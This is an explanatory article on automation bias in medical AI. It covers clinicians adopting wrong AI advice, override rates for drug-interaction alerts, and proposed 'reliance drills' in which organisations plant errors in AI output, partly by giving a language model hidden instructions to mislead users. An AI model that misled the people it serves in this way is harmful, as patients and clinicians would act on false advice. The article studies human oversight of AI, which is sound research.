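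The drop from about 80% to 20% isn't an estimate of what happens in clinics. The AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and Sánchez notes that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The figures also don't show what the radiologists would have scored without a suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI, and its very experienced readers seemed unaffected by the AI's false marks. Nine readers looked at brain scans, on some of which the AI had marked an aneurysm that didn't exist. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only seven of 30 with them. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to establish that specialists are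 always unaffected by false marks, but the result suggests that a safeguard for trainees might waste their seniors' time.

An AI can also mislead by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A system that warns about doubtful suggestions would not help here, because the AI made no suggestion about these cancers.

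The same review also describes an experiment that included a comparison with a human adviser, which the chatbot experiments lacked. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so at least in that experiment, physicians' trouble with wrong advice was not specific to AI.

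### When the AI makes its own mistakes

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

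The AI would have done better alone, judging by the counts behind the published rates, which put it right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). In 61 cases the physicians started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the AI's right one, while in 17 they gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Underreliance therefore led to more wrong answers than overreliance in the strict sense, though the paper's title mentions only overreliance.

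The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations can make an answer easier to check, but a source that appears to support a wrong answer may also make that answer more convincing. The evidence for this is correlational, so people the AI had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. The bottom row also contains only 48 cases. Trusting the sources was mostly sensible, since the AI was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% on the others.

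Real AI errors are rare, so the rate of harm depends heavily on whether it is calculated over all readings or only those in which the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings but equivalent to 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong. A hospital that reports only the first figure will look safe as long as its AI is accurate, even if nobody checks the AI's output.

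A low rate of automation bias can also hide a net loss in accuracy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments in which experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. The experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and introducing 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7%, but the switches produced a net increase of nine errors.

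Doctors who agree with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a simulation in which 13 family doctors spoke to 260 virtual patients with difficult conditions. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140. When the AI was wrong and the doctors saw its suggestions, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When it was wrong and its suggestions were hidden, they still did so in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8.

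Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three permitted diagnoses was right, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Both results come from cases the researchers selected for their difficulty.

### Warnings that doctors override

Drug-interaction alerts are a real-world example of a blanket intervention. Prescribing software compares each new drug with the patient's other medicines and interrupts the doctor when it finds a combination on its list. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such alerts (92.2%) in 2020. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports lower rates in a different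 Saudi sample of 46,212 medication alerts, where physicians overrode between 22% and 29%, depending on the type of visit. It contrasts these with rates of 49% to 96% in other studies.

Too many warnings can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

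But an override isn't necessarily a mistake. In Alanazi and colleagues' data, the most common reason physicians gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they answered honestly, they were following the advice in most of the overrides, even though they dismissed the warning. But they may have picked whichever reason was quickest to select.

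Many alerts should be dismissed. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers judged most of the responses appropriate. Dismissing every alert unread would have been right about 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 appropriate alerts.

The override rate alone can't distinguish that person from a careful one. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found high override rates but no consistent measure of alert fatigue. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to decide which alerts were worth heeding, then track whether people less often respond appropriately as time passes.

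These records suggest that people might also dismiss flags from a detector of overreliance. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had used before anyone evaluated it independently. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of cases. The worse of the two detectors in the earlier cost calculation raised 46 false alarms for every six useful flags, which is a similar rate. That calculation assumed people would check every flagged answer. If they dismissed 90% of the flags, as doctors often do with drug alerts, the detector would stop 0.3 errors per 100 answers instead of three.

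The usual remedy is to show fewer, more relevant alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that hospitals commonly tailor alerts by severity or clinical relevance, or by patient information such as laboratory results. Some alerts malfunction and need repair instead. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder, meant for checking the medicines of patients entering hospital, that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

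Some warnings are more targeted, such as alerts about common anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down more slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 such alerts (63%) between 2020 and 2024. The annual rate stayed between 60% and 66%, so there was no sign of growing fatigue.

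Clinicians accepted only 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 96% for everyone else, a figure inferred from the counts. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. Acceptance also ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency medicine, so a high rate may depend as much on who receives an alert as on how well it was designed.

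### Planting errors at work

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing staff directly. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI's advice and watches whether the user catches it. The model is the phishing simulation, in which companies send employees fake scam emails. Hunter and colleagues use the strict definition of overreliance, so the altered advice should be worse than what the person would have produced alone. They describe five steps:

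1. *Decide how to impair the AI.* The mistake must be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. An investigator can edit the advice by hand or give the language model hidden instructions to mislead the user.
2. *Assess the risk.* An unannounced drill during normal work gives a more realistic result, while a training environment is safer.
3. *Run the drill.* The organisation records who rejects the faulty advice and who tries to follow it.
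4. *Look for harm.* Investigators correct any consequences, explain the exercise to the user and monitor staff morale.
5. *Correct overreliance.* They start with a warning and move on to a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the decision process or remove the AI.

In the medical example, an AI assistant drafts replies to patients' emails. As a drill, the language model would add a small amount of wrong medical information to perhaps one email in a thousand. The system would block all sending during the drill and flag any doctor who tried to send the faulty draft. Doctors could suspend drills when a message was urgent.

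Patient safety depends on that block working every time. Hunter and colleagues accept that live drills are too dangerous in some settings, such as nuclear command. They suggest that in hospitals, a manager could time the drills to avoid emergencies.

Rare drills are safer but provide little information about each doctor. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day would see a drill about every 50 working days, or four or five times a year, and one miss is too little to judge that doctor by. More frequent drills would measure individuals better, but they would make the AI seem less reliable than it is and could teach doctors to reject good drafts. Pooling results across a department would help if the aim is to evaluate the system rather than individual staff.

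Staff can't consent to a drill programme they don't know about, but they will check more carefully than usual if they know when a drill will happen. A hospital could tell staff about the drills without giving dates. That might make them more careful all the time, which would be good for safety but would make the results a misleading measure of how they behave without drills. Drills can also delay replies to patients. Hunter and colleagues warn that constant testing could make employees anxious, and that some might switch to outside AI tools that nobody monitors.

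The proposal includes no results from a drill. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students, in which some would work without AI, some with AI, and some with AI that had one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. The physician trials described above also used planted errors, but with written cases and research participants. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a related classroom pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a web application with a chatbot. None of this shows how a drill would work with busy staff and real patients.

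### A human reviewer on paper

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output and stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". Hunter and colleagues quote that phrase from the 2021 draft, and the adopted law keeps it. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported that month.

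People who know about overreliance can still miss an AI's errors. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had spent 20 hours learning about language models and were free to ignore ChatGPT, but its wrong advice still lowered their scores.

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 medical reports, of which 20 contain a serious error. One doctor signs all 1,000 without reading them. Another reads every report and corrects 15 of the errors. Both doctors are qualified, can override the AI and approved every final report. Their records differ only in the 15 drafts (1.5%) that the second doctor changed. Someone who didn't know which drafts were wrong might take the first doctor's perfect agreement as evidence that the AI was accurate.

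A minimum override rate wouldn't solve this, because the first doctor could meet it by changing reports at random. People can override much automated advice without reading it, as happened with the drug alerts.

Sánchez notes that clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

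Reviewers may also become less able to catch errors as they get used to AI. Sánchez cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, and the study doesn't show whether any loss of skill lasts.

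*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, acknowledges that automation bias can weaken a radiologist's ability to oversee AI. A rule to address this problem would require evidence of how many known AI errors reviewers catch. It would also require a count of the correct AI answers they change, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
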